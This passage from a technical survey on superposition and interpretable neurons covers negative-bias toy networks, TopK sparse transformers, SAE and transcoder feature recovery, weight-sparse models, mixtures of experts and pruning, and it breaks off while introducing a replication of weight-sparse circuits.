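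The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which kept them from firing on weak signals. In one of the networks, such a neuron fired only when its feature's apparent strength exceeded about 0.4, because weaker signals were more likely to be interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1. No neuron fires at first with biases that low, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until the neurons could train, and turned off the decay for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. An L1 penalty on activations produced similar results at its best setting, but a stronger penalty hurt performance and a weaker one left more neurons polysemantic.

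These networks had more than enough neurons, and the results were less favourable when neurons were scarce. The negative starting bias slightly increased the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons for the 512 features, and slightly reduced it in networks with more than 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that networks use polysemanticity to compensate for having too few neurons. When they made features so common that about 128 were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

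Even the cleanest networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to most of the features. The group had 65 neurons when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 with 32 dimensions and 130 with 128. Their biases were positive, so the ReLU rarely clipped them, and together they acted almost like a linear map that raised each output slightly in proportion to the strength of its feature. They passed along all 512 features in superposition but did very little nonlinear computation. Some superposition therefore remained in storage, while another set of neurons computed separately.

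The collision formula predicts dozens of neurons shared by pairs of features in a layer this size, but nearly every feature had its own neuron. The two results are probably compatible. The neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' model can't take negative values, and its features often occur together, so two features sharing a neuron would interfere.

The method was less reliable on another task, in which the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature. More monosemantic networks had a lower loss on this task, but a negative starting bias didn't produce them without a high learning rate or a slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues also hoped to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing connections at random before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better for the same amount of computation.

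A year later Bricken and colleagues, who included Jermyn, reported that clean and mixed solutions no longer seemed to have equal losses on more realistic tasks. The original experiments show that a network can use dedicated neurons to read features that are in superposition. But those experiments used squared error and networks with more neurons than they needed, so they don't conflict with the argument about cross-entropy.

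### Small values and exact zeros

SoLU, an L1 penalty and a negative starting bias all discourage activity without preventing it. SoLU, for example, multiplies each input by a positive number, so it can make an activation tiny but can't reduce it to zero.

An L1 penalty has a similar weakness, because it depends on the size of an activation and not on how much information the activation carries. In a ReLU layer, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but reduces the neuron's penalty by 90%. Unless something also restricts the weights, the penalty can fall without any neuron firing on fewer inputs. The network in *Incidental polysemanticity* avoided this by using the same weights for writing and reading. A starting bias is weaker still, because training can change it.

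An exact zero closes this loophole because no later layer can amplify it. Korznikov and colleagues say this distinguishes their TopK models from SoLU, whose soft sparsity doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. The same distinction applies to weights. Unlike a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, a mild penalty might have left the fourth-power network's small negative weights in place.

Setting activations to exactly zero doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, as the one-hot models of Bricken and colleagues show. A hard limit on activity removes the reason to share neurons only if the layer is also wide enough, so the later sparse models combine strict limits with many more neurons.

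## Language models that keep only the K strongest neurons

Korznikov and colleagues combined a hard limit on activity with unusually wide layers in a small language model, the Sparse Transformer. It has five layers, and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in its training set, TinyStories. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)).

Each row of V_in is the direction in which one neuron reads the stream, and the matching column of V_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream when it fires. The TopK rule limits the layer's output to a weighted sum of at most K of these output vectors. The attention layers and the stream have no such limit.

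### The trade-off between width and K

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions, combining seven widths (256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) with five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). The validation loss, which is the cross-entropy on stories outside the training set, roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider brings it back down. The fit explains 94% of the variation among the models, but they all started from the same random seed and learned from the same simple stories.

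The drawback of limiting active neurons looks larger in comparison with a model that has no limit. The main Sparse Transformer has 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, while the dense model with about the same loss has only 1,024 per layer. Since only eight neurons per layer fire on each token, Korznikov and colleagues hope that larger models could accommodate the extra neurons. They point to mixture-of-experts models, which already widen their MLP layers 8 to 64 times and use only a few blocks of neurons for each token.

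Very wide layers also leave more neurons unused. A neuron that is never among the top K gets no training signal, so the team reset any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. With 16,384 neurons and K = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were still dead at the end of training, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

### How interpretable the neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues scored a model's neurons by picking 100 at random and having the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the text on which it fired most strongly. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then judged which of 20 new examples the neuron fired on. The neuron fired on ten of them and was silent on the other ten. The AutoInterp score is the share of correct answers.

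| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | AutoInterp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 (0.82–0.91) |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 (0.61–0.72) |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 (0.55–0.65) |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 (0.51–0.61) |
| Random guessing | – | – | 0.5 |

The dense model of equal width scores far below the sparse one, so width alone doesn't make neurons interpretable. The comparison leaves open whether a small K would be enough without the width, because it includes no narrow model with K = 8. In a layer of 256 neurons with eight active, the average neuron would fire on one token in 32, compared with one in 1,024 in the main model, and would probably have to be used for many more features. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, so others could check this.

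They also inspected 20 neurons by hand and found an understandable concept for each. One fires on loud noises, and another fires when a story reaches its moral. Weak activations sometimes fit the concept less well. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. It also fires, at a tenth of its peak strength, on the word "it" in a sentence about a flickering light that Lily didn't like. The AutoInterp score gives such cases little weight because it samples active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired.

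The model's circuits are small. The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues set every MLP neuron outside a circuit to zero and enlarged the circuit until the model recovered at least 95% of that probability, which took eleven neurons. One of these neurons responds to a character's hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across this prompt and 15 others, all but one of the circuits reached 95% within 50 neurons, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

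Ablating a circuit often left much of the behaviour intact. Ablating the eleven neurons for "eat" reduced its probability to a fifth. On another prompt, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but ablating them reduced its probability by only about 10% because other neurons supported the same prediction. As a control, the team ablated eleven random neurons in the "eat" example, which changed almost nothing. This control is weak because at most 40 neurons fire on each token across the five layers. A ten-token prompt therefore activates at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons, and a random set of eleven usually contains none of them. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits in an ordinary dense model, so such circuits don't set sparse models apart.

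### What a score for single neurons can miss

The scores do make one kind of superposition unlikely. In the four-block code described earlier, each of 8,192 neurons fires for 2,048 features. If those features were unrelated, no short description would fit any neuron, and the score would be close to 0.5. Most neurons in the Sparse Transformer evidently don't work this way, at least when they fire strongly. A minority still might, because the reported score is an average. If every neuron scored either 1 or 0.5, an average of 0.866 would mean that 27% of them had no usable description.

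A code that shares neurons among related features would pass the test. Suppose six neurons stand for red, blue, green, cat, dog and bird, and a coloured animal activates one colour neuron and one animal neuron. Each neuron has a perfect one-word description, but together the six can distinguish nine features such as "red cat". Later layers would have to read the neurons in combination, and would suffer from interference because a red cat and a blue dog together activate the same four neurons as a blue cat and a red dog. Whether this is superposition depends on whether the network uses "red cat" as a feature of its own or only ever uses the colour and the animal separately. AutoInterp can't settle this because it evaluates each neuron separately.

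Combinations of units do carry information in some other networks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* traces how Gemma 3 4B, a dense model, translates the Russian word for "red". In the layer studied, no neuron is dedicated to the colour, and three polysemantic neurons represent it together. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a toy model that tracks several hidden sources behind its data. The best group of SAE units explained 89% of the variation in the model's estimate of one source's state, while individual units covered only part of the range. Neither network was trained with a TopK limit, and Korznikov and colleagues didn't look for such joint codes in theirs.

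### 8,192 output vectors in 256 dimensions

Even with one feature per neuron, the Sparse Transformer's output vectors must overlap in the residual stream, because each layer has 32 of them for every dimension. By the Welch bound, some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.06.

To recover the features, a reader therefore needs a further assumption, usually sparsity, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) notes. TopK makes that assumption true for each layer's output. For k active features out of n, compressed sensing calls for a number of dimensions of order k ln(n/k), which here is

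8 · ln(8,192/8) ≈ 55.

This scaling estimate omits a constant factor and assumes well-spread vectors. But even if that factor were four, the result would be below 256, so the output of a single layer probably preserves which eight neurons fired.

However, the stream has to carry the outputs of all the layers. By the end of the model, the five MLP layers have added at most 40 of their 40,960 output vectors to it. The same estimate then gives 40 · ln(40,960/40) ≈ 277, slightly more than the 256 dimensions available, even without counting the token embedding or the attention layers. The model may therefore be unable to keep every neuron's output readable to the end, but it doesn't need to, since later layers can ignore or cancel whatever they don't use.

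The TopK rule also reduces the overlap's effect on the next layer. Every neuron that reads the stream picks up some interference from unrelated outputs, but for most neurons the interference has no effect unless it lifts them into the top eight. A layer can therefore keep a dedicated neuron for each feature, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues. In the Sparse Transformer, limiting the number of active neurons may have moved superposition from the neurons to the stream between them.

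### Searching for neurons that are already known

Korznikov and colleagues know the output vector of every neuron in their model, so they could test whether an SAE or a transcoder finds these vectors from activations alone. They trained one of each on the model's middle layer, both with 8,192 units and K = 8 to match the layer. The SAE learned to reconstruct the layer's output, and the transcoder learned to predict that output from the layer's input. For each true output vector, they found the learned vector with the highest cosine similarity.

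The average similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, or angles of about 62 and 45 degrees. The closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance, but neither recovered the neurons accurately.

The SAE's failure is more surprising because the task suited it well. Every output of the layer is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and the SAE could have represented that list exactly. Instead, it learned other vectors and still explained about 96% of the variance. One possible cause is that many different dictionaries can fit the same activations when there are more features than dimensions, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out. Another is the SAE's encoder, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests may be too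 simple to find the right sparse code even when the dictionary is known.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an SAE with K set too low mixes features together even when they are only slightly correlated. When Korznikov and colleagues reduced the SAE's K to 4, its average similarity fell to 0.378. The transcoder did better than the SAE in all five configurations they tried, including ones in which its activation rule no longer matched the real layer's. They think this is because the transcoder has to reproduce how the output depends on the input, which rules out many solutions that only fit the outputs.

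Transcoder features also match neurons in ordinary models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined one layer of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders of different widths. As width increased, the share of neurons with a closely matching feature (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) rose from 78% to 93%.

These results limit what we could learn from an SAE about a hidden code in a sparse model. The SAE might reconstruct the activations well with the wrong features, and if it found no hidden features, the model could still have some.

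### Compressing the sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also studied what happens when the features of a wide, sparse layer have to fit into fewer neurons. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons, the student, to imitate the middle layer of the Sparse Transformer, the teacher. The student had no limit on how many neurons could be active at once, and it reproduced the teacher's outputs with an error of about 8% of their variance.

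For each teacher neuron, the team averaged the student's activations over all the inputs on which that neuron fired. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Each student neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its total from about 150 teacher neurons. These numbers are consistent, since the teacher has eight times as many neurons and 8 × 20 = 160. One student neuron combined four teacher neurons that fire on "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promote, respectively, body parts, verbs, words such as "again", and expressions of time. Teacher neurons that often fired together also tended to share student neurons.

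The student's weights showed the same mixing. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the associated teacher neurons, counting stronger associations more heavily. This average had a typical cosine similarity of 0.60 with the student neuron's own weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

Compression therefore produced polysemantic neurons from features a model had learned from real text. It is less clear whether the student computes in superposition. Up to seven other teacher neurons fire at the same time as the one under study, so the averages don't isolate its effect. The student was also trained to minimize squared error against sums of overlapping output vectors. In Braun and colleagues' compressed-computation network, a similar overlap lowered the loss without letting the network compute more functions than it had neurons. A stronger test would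 check whether each teacher neuron's activation can be recovered individually from the activations of the student's 1,024 neurons.

### Gates in other parts of the network

Two other designs put the sparse step elsewhere. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies TopK to the hidden states that pass from one layer to the next. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) limits what each MLP layer can read.

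| | What is sparse | What stays dense |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | MLP neurons: 8 of 8,192 | Residual stream, attention |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Hidden states: 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates | MLP neurons, the last two layers |
| Mack and colleagues | Input to each MLP layer: 48 of about 32,768 features | Residual stream, attention, MLP neurons |

Takahashi and colleagues apply the TopK rule to hidden states. They phase it in over the first fifth of training and exempt the last two layers because doing so improved predictions. In a model with 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates, the rule raised perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) from 11.76 to 14.96. Doubling the number of coordinates lowered it to 11.63, so a TopK model needed about twice the width to match a dense one.

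They conclude that the constraint doesn't materially degrade performance, but some of their benchmark results contradict this. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% with 1,024 coordinates and from 64% to 33% with 2,048. Guessing gives about 25%. In a Japanese-language follow-up with the same title, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) widened the TopK model to 3,072 coordinates. The wider model predicted text better than a dense model with 1,024 coordinates. It came within about one percentage point of the dense model on average over six benchmarks, but was ten points behind on ARC-Easy.

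The coordinates of the sparse states are more selective than those of a dense model. Takahashi and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each coordinate's activation is spread over the vocabulary. The entropy was between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers and more than 9 in the early layers of the dense model. Assuming natural logarithms, 6 to 7 corresponds to an even spread over roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens. Some of the reduction follows directly from the top-K rule, which sets most activations to zero.

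The state cannot have a separate coordinate for each token, because the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the state has at most 2,048 coordinates. If the state records exactly which token the model has just read, it must use combinations of coordinates. The rule leaves more than enough capacity for this, since the choice of 64 coordinates out of 1,024 can convey about 341 bits, compared with 89 bits for the choice of neurons in the Sparse Transformer.

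Single coordinates still have recognisable effects. Increasing one that responds to "work" made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about a power plant and its engines. Late in training, the same coordinate responded to "work" in nearly every layer. The coordinate therefore influences text about work, but it may have other functions too.

The description also leaves unclear whether TopK acts before or after a layer's output is added to the residual stream. If it acts before, the stream need not be sparse, since 16 layers that each write to a separate set of 64 coordinates would fill all 1,024.

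Mack and colleagues insert a bottleneck in front of each MLP layer. The bottleneck describes the current vector in the residual stream as a weighted sum of 48 feature directions, chosen from a fixed list of about 32,768, and passes only that sum to the MLP. Storing learned directions for every layer would have increased their model from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters, so they compute each direction from the binary form of the feature's number in the list.

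The directions of the first d features are the coordinate axes, where d is the number of dimensions. For the other features, which are the majority, each coordinate is 1/√d if a fixed subset of the binary digits contains an even number of ones and −1/√d if it contains an odd number. Mack and colleagues chose the subsets using an error-correcting code, so any two of these directions have opposite signs on close to half of their coordinates. The agreements and disagreements nearly cancel, and the inner product of two directions is never more than 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.04 for d = 2,048.

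This model has superposition by design, with 16 feature directions per dimension. But researchers know the directions and can record which features the bottleneck selected, so they don't need to infer the active features from the activations. The simple coherence guarantee from compressed sensing wouldn't ensure that such inference works, because at this level of overlap it covers only 11 active features and the model has 48.

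Mack and colleagues argue that there is no hidden channel, since any feature that the MLP acts on must appear in the sparse code. This is nearly true of the MLP's input. The only other information that gets through is the length of the original vector, because the bottleneck rescales its output to match. But the argument doesn't cover how the MLP computes with that input. The MLP's neurons are dense and can share functions, and they can respond to combinations of the 48 features. Attention also bypasses the bottleneck and reads the full residual stream. Mack and colleagues tried adding a bottleneck before attention, but it made the features less interpretable.

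A feature in the list can also have two meanings. Its strength can be positive or negative, and Mack and colleagues found that the two signs usually stood for unrelated concepts, much like the opposed pairs in the toy models, so they count each sign as a separate feature when they measure interpretability. Even so, the AutoInterp score was 0.796, lower than the 0.859 and 0.891 for two types of SAE trained on a dense model.

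In causal tests on three tasks, including choosing between "he" and "she", editing one to four of the bottleneck's features changed the model's answer more often than editing the same number of SAE features. The researchers estimate that training a model with the bottleneck takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model with similar performance, mainly because it needs more text.

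## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Limiting how many neurons are active leaves the weights dense. For example, each neuron in the Sparse Transformer can read from and write to all 256 coordinates of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited each neuron to a few of these connections.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in the style of GPT-2, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, on Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They did the same with biases and token embeddings. The number of entries kept falls steadily over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight at zero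 can become nonzero again only if an update makes it larger, in absolute value, than one of the surviving weights.

Activations are restricted less tightly than weights. At most one in four can be nonzero wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes, or writes back to the stream, but this limit doesn't apply to the stream itself.

To prevent dead neurons, the researchers also avoided leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights. They suspect this makes randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic, because it keeps alive some neurons that are useless to the model.

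Having few nonzero weights should discourage a model from spreading a concept over several coordinates of the residual stream, as Gao and colleagues argue. If one neuron writes a concept and ten later neurons read it, the model needs 11 weights when the concept has its own coordinate, but 33, plus any that cancel interference, when it is spread over three.

### Circuits with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, to test how well the models separate their functions. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss. A node is a neuron, a channel (one coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value vector), or a coordinate at which a layer reads from or writes to the stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They selected the nodes to keep by optimization and replaced every other node's activation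 with its average over the training data.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. But limiting the number of nonzero weights reduces the number of edges directly, even if each neuron serves as many functions as before, so the factor of 16 doesn't measure how much functions still share neurons.

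Lowering L0 in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the model at the same L0 improved both. A wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron but more possible positions for them. Limiting activations improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction up to a point, then worsened it. The researchers also report that, with sparse weights, more neurons could be active before features became polysemantic.

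These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed it as a challenge to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

### Closing a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes a Python string with the same kind of quote that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quote, and the layer writes two signals to the residual stream, one that is positive after either kind of quote and one that is positive after a double quote but negative after a single quote. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it makes the matching quote more likely. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

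The signal whose sign distinguishes the two kinds of quote isn't superposition, because the kind of quote is a single property. In Mack and colleagues' bottleneck model, however, the two signs of a feature usually represented unrelated concepts.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 could serve other functions. In activations across all the training data, some of the circuit's nodes were still exactly monosemantic and others were not. One of the attention head's outputs was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else, but the researchers picked this example because it was so clean.

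Circuits for two other tasks have many more outside connections:

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Count nested brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from 59 parts left out of the explanation |

Gao and colleagues think someone could find the string-closing circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubt this for the other two.

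The bracket circuit stores nesting depth as the strength of one coordinate. It computes this by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the model does make the predicted mistake on long lists. Knowing only when an activation is nonzero would therefore miss the information in its strength. The researchers also tried restricting every activation in a circuit to two values. The results were noisy, but among models of the same size, those with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this better. Models with very few connections may rely more on activation strengths.

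### What single weights do across all text

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether a short description can specify when a weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data, whereas a circuit describes what a weight does on one task. It compares two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one that Jacob Drori trained on simple stories, with two dense ones. The dense models are Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, and a model of Drori's with the same architecture as his sparse one.

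The method sets one weight to zero and measures how much the model's predictions change at each token. A language model sees the passages that account for 90% of the change and writes 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that picks out the tokens where the weight should matter. To score a description, the researchers restore the weight only at those tokens and measure the share r of the lost performance that returns. They then restore it only at the other tokens, which gives a share v. The score is

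min(r, 1 − v),

and a weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and picks out no more than half of all tokens. Picking out half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

| Model | Score on the text used to write the description | Score on new text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
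| Drori, dense | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. (The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the single test on new text.) Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison. By the strictest test, the sparse one has about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models fail that test. Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter pass.

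Some failures come from the method. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The descriptions are also limited to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also mention any of the previous eight. A weight that depends on the meaning of a passage would probably fail even if its role were clear.

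Individual weights can also be more specific than the neuron they feed. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

But interpretable weights don't rule out superposition among neurons. In the four-neuron code from the first section, each of the twelve input weights belongs to exactly one feature. If only one feature is present at a time, setting a weight to zero changes the output only when that weight's feature is present. So every input weight would pass the test, even though the features share neurons.

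### Sharing that remains

Gao and colleagues found such sharing in their own models. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes, and those nodes also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models. Some of this may be polysemanticity without superposition, as in the small network that computed eight ANDs with overlapping codes on sixteen neurons. Distinguishing that from superposition would require knowing how many features the sparse models have.

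Simplifying a circuit can also hide sharing. In the bracket circuit, the researchers removed some parts that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate, a step they warn "can hide superposition". In the four-neuron code, for example, the reader for the feature {1, 2} computes ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1). In a task where no other feature occurs, neuron 2 looks redundant, because ReLU(2n₁ − 1) gives the same answers. But if the feature {1, 3} or {1, 4} occurs, the simplified reader wrongly outputs 1, because it no longer uses neuron 2 to distinguish them from {1, 2}.

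Gao and colleagues therefore checked their simplifications on the full range of training text. In one case, two attention layers wrote almost proportional signals to the same coordinate of the stream. Replacing the later signal with a linear function of the earlier one raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for removing it. In the other case, a linear replacement for the last MLP layer's output raised the loss by 0.00006, compared with 0.00027 for removing it. Both linear replacements avoided about four fifths of the loss increase caused by removal. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two attention layers are unlikely to share a code in superposition. This seems reasonable, but the remaining fifth could still include a small amount of superposition.

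They offer two possible explanations for the sharing that remains. A little superposition across small groups of nodes may be better for the model than fully monosemantic nodes, or the models may be too narrow, with widths in the thousands, whereas typical SAEs have millions of units.

Even in a model with so few connections, sharing neurons between features can save weights when the features are related. For example, giving each of the nine coloured animals from the previous section its own neuron takes nine input weights, while using three colour neurons and three animal neurons takes 18. However, a later neuron that responds to anything red then needs one weight instead of three. With five or more later neurons that each respond to a single colour or a single animal, sharing uses fewer weights in total.

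Training a series of wider models with the same L0 would help decide between the explanations. If the models are too narrow, the number of unrelated functions per neuron should keep falling towards one as width increases. If a little superposition helps the model, the number should level off above one even when the model has spare neurons. Gao and colleagues have shown that circuits shrink as models widen, but circuit size doesn't measure the number of functions per neuron. They also report many dead neurons, so the comparison should include only live ones.

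Even a levelling off would be ambiguous, because training might have failed to find a better solution. The researchers doubt that their method searches efficiently through the possible placements of the nonzero weights. One could test this by splitting the shared neurons by hand and continuing training. If sharing came back and the loss fell, the model would perform better with sharing than without it.

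### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, split neurons in this way in much smaller networks. One network had eight neurons and had to detect whether any of eight ANDs was true, each with four inputs of its own. After some training, they replaced every neuron with two, gave each half of the original inputs, and removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. They then continued training:

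| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight neurons, not split | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 88.7% |
| Split so that the inputs to each AND stay together | 99.4% |

Two ANDs interfere in a neuron that receives all eight of their inputs. Kong and colleagues calculate that randomly splitting each neuron into α parts divides the expected number of such collisions by about α^(2k − 1), where k is the number of inputs per AND. Here α is 2 and k is 4, so the factor is 128. But random splits also separate inputs to the same AND. A given neuron has only about a one in ten chance of keeping all four inputs of an AND in the same half. In a layer of eight neurons, roughly four in ten ANDs would therefore have no neuron that receives all their inputs, which may be why random splits did worse.

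Splitting also made the features overlap less, and across networks of different widths the reduction in overlap correlated closely with the gain in accuracy. The gains were largest with many ANDs per neuron, but with eight original neurons they stopped growing beyond about 16 ANDs. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights generally did worse if the new neurons' inputs overlapped, so adding neurons wasn't enough by itself to produce the full gain.

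These results support the view that a shortage of neurons causes much of the interference. Kong and colleagues found similar gains in image classifiers but didn't test transformers. In their experiments, random splits did about as well as splits based on the learned features. Splitting also can't reduce the number of weights that the features require, and Adler and Shavit's counting argument sets a minimum for that number.

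### Dividing a network into experts

Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts. They expect that a model could then have more nonzero weights before it starts to compute in superposition, because each input would use only a few of the experts, which are blocks of neurons.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied this idea for feature storage, using toy models that compress a list of features and then recover it. They call a feature monosemantic if it has little interference, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Their results therefore concern superposition and don't show that individual neurons became easier to interpret.

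Every model had 100 features to store in 20 dimensions, which were either in one dense layer or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. But the dense model had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the reduction in superposition therefore seems to come from storing fewer features.

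When some features mattered more than others, experts represented only the most important ones without interference. Every expert stored all its features in superposition when the features were equally important. Superposition also occurred when the experts together had enough dimensions for every feature. In models with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature free of interference, probably because only one expert handled each input and had to recover whichever features occurred together.

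Chaudhari and colleagues describe how a model could avoid superposition completely by having one expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and three active at a time, this would take 161,700 experts. They only study models that store features, so they don't test whether experts reduce computation in superposition.

### Pruning a dense model after training

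Training a dense model normally and then removing most of its weights would take far less compute. Experiments on image models suggest that this doesn't make neurons more monosemantic.

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, and counted the units whose strongest activations matched a human concept such as an object or a texture. The count stayed about the same until fewer than 17% of the weights remained, and then fell along with accuracy. The test uses only the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations, so it could have missed changes in the weaker ones.

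Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer and then trained it further to recover accuracy. For each class of image, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last block that mattered most and measured how well each one separated that class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 after removing 70% of the weights and 0.774 after removing 90%. A dense model with the same extra training scored 0.773, so most of the decline came from the extra training. In a second vision transformer, pruning made the neurons slightly less specific than the extra training alone did.

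Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about each class. These circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights after pruning, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. Their share of the model's nodes grew slightly, from 15.0% to between 15.6% and 15.9%.

Zhang suggests that a model trained under a sparsity constraint can organize its computation around that constraint, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organized. The models of Gao and colleagues fit this idea, since they start dense but spend half of training at their final sparsity. The image classifier that Frankle and Bau pruned fits less well. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, but its units became no more interpretable. However, its accuracy fell while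 it still had more than a tenth of its weights, compared with a thousandth in the sparsest language models, and pruning added no neurons to take over shared functions. Interpretable units may require extreme sparsity or extra width as well as training under the constraint.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of three small language models before and after pruning. In Llama 3.2 1B, 71% of the SAE features had a close match after the better of two pruning methods removed half the weights. Part of this agreement may come from starting both SAEs with the same random seed, because SAEs trained from different seeds on the same model matched on fewer than 4% of their features. Rare features survived much better than common ones. Pruning therefore seems to preserve much of the residual stream's encoding, at least for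 rare features, but Borobia and colleagues didn't measure whether individual neurons became more monosemantic.

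## Does a small circuit show that superposition is absent?

A dozen nodes can be enough to close a string, and 200 neurons to choose between "is" and "are". To conclude from such small circuits that these models compute with individual neurons, we have to assume that the full model produces the behaviour in the same way as the isolated circuit, and that the circuit's neurons have no other functions on other text.

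### Replicating the weight-sparse circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment of Gao and colleagues on a smaller scale. Drori did this work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic and posted it on the forum LessWrong. The models have two layers and learned from simple stories. One is dense, and the other three keep between one weight in 64 and one in 500. Drori looked for circuits for three tasks:

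- choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach,";
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him";
- ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

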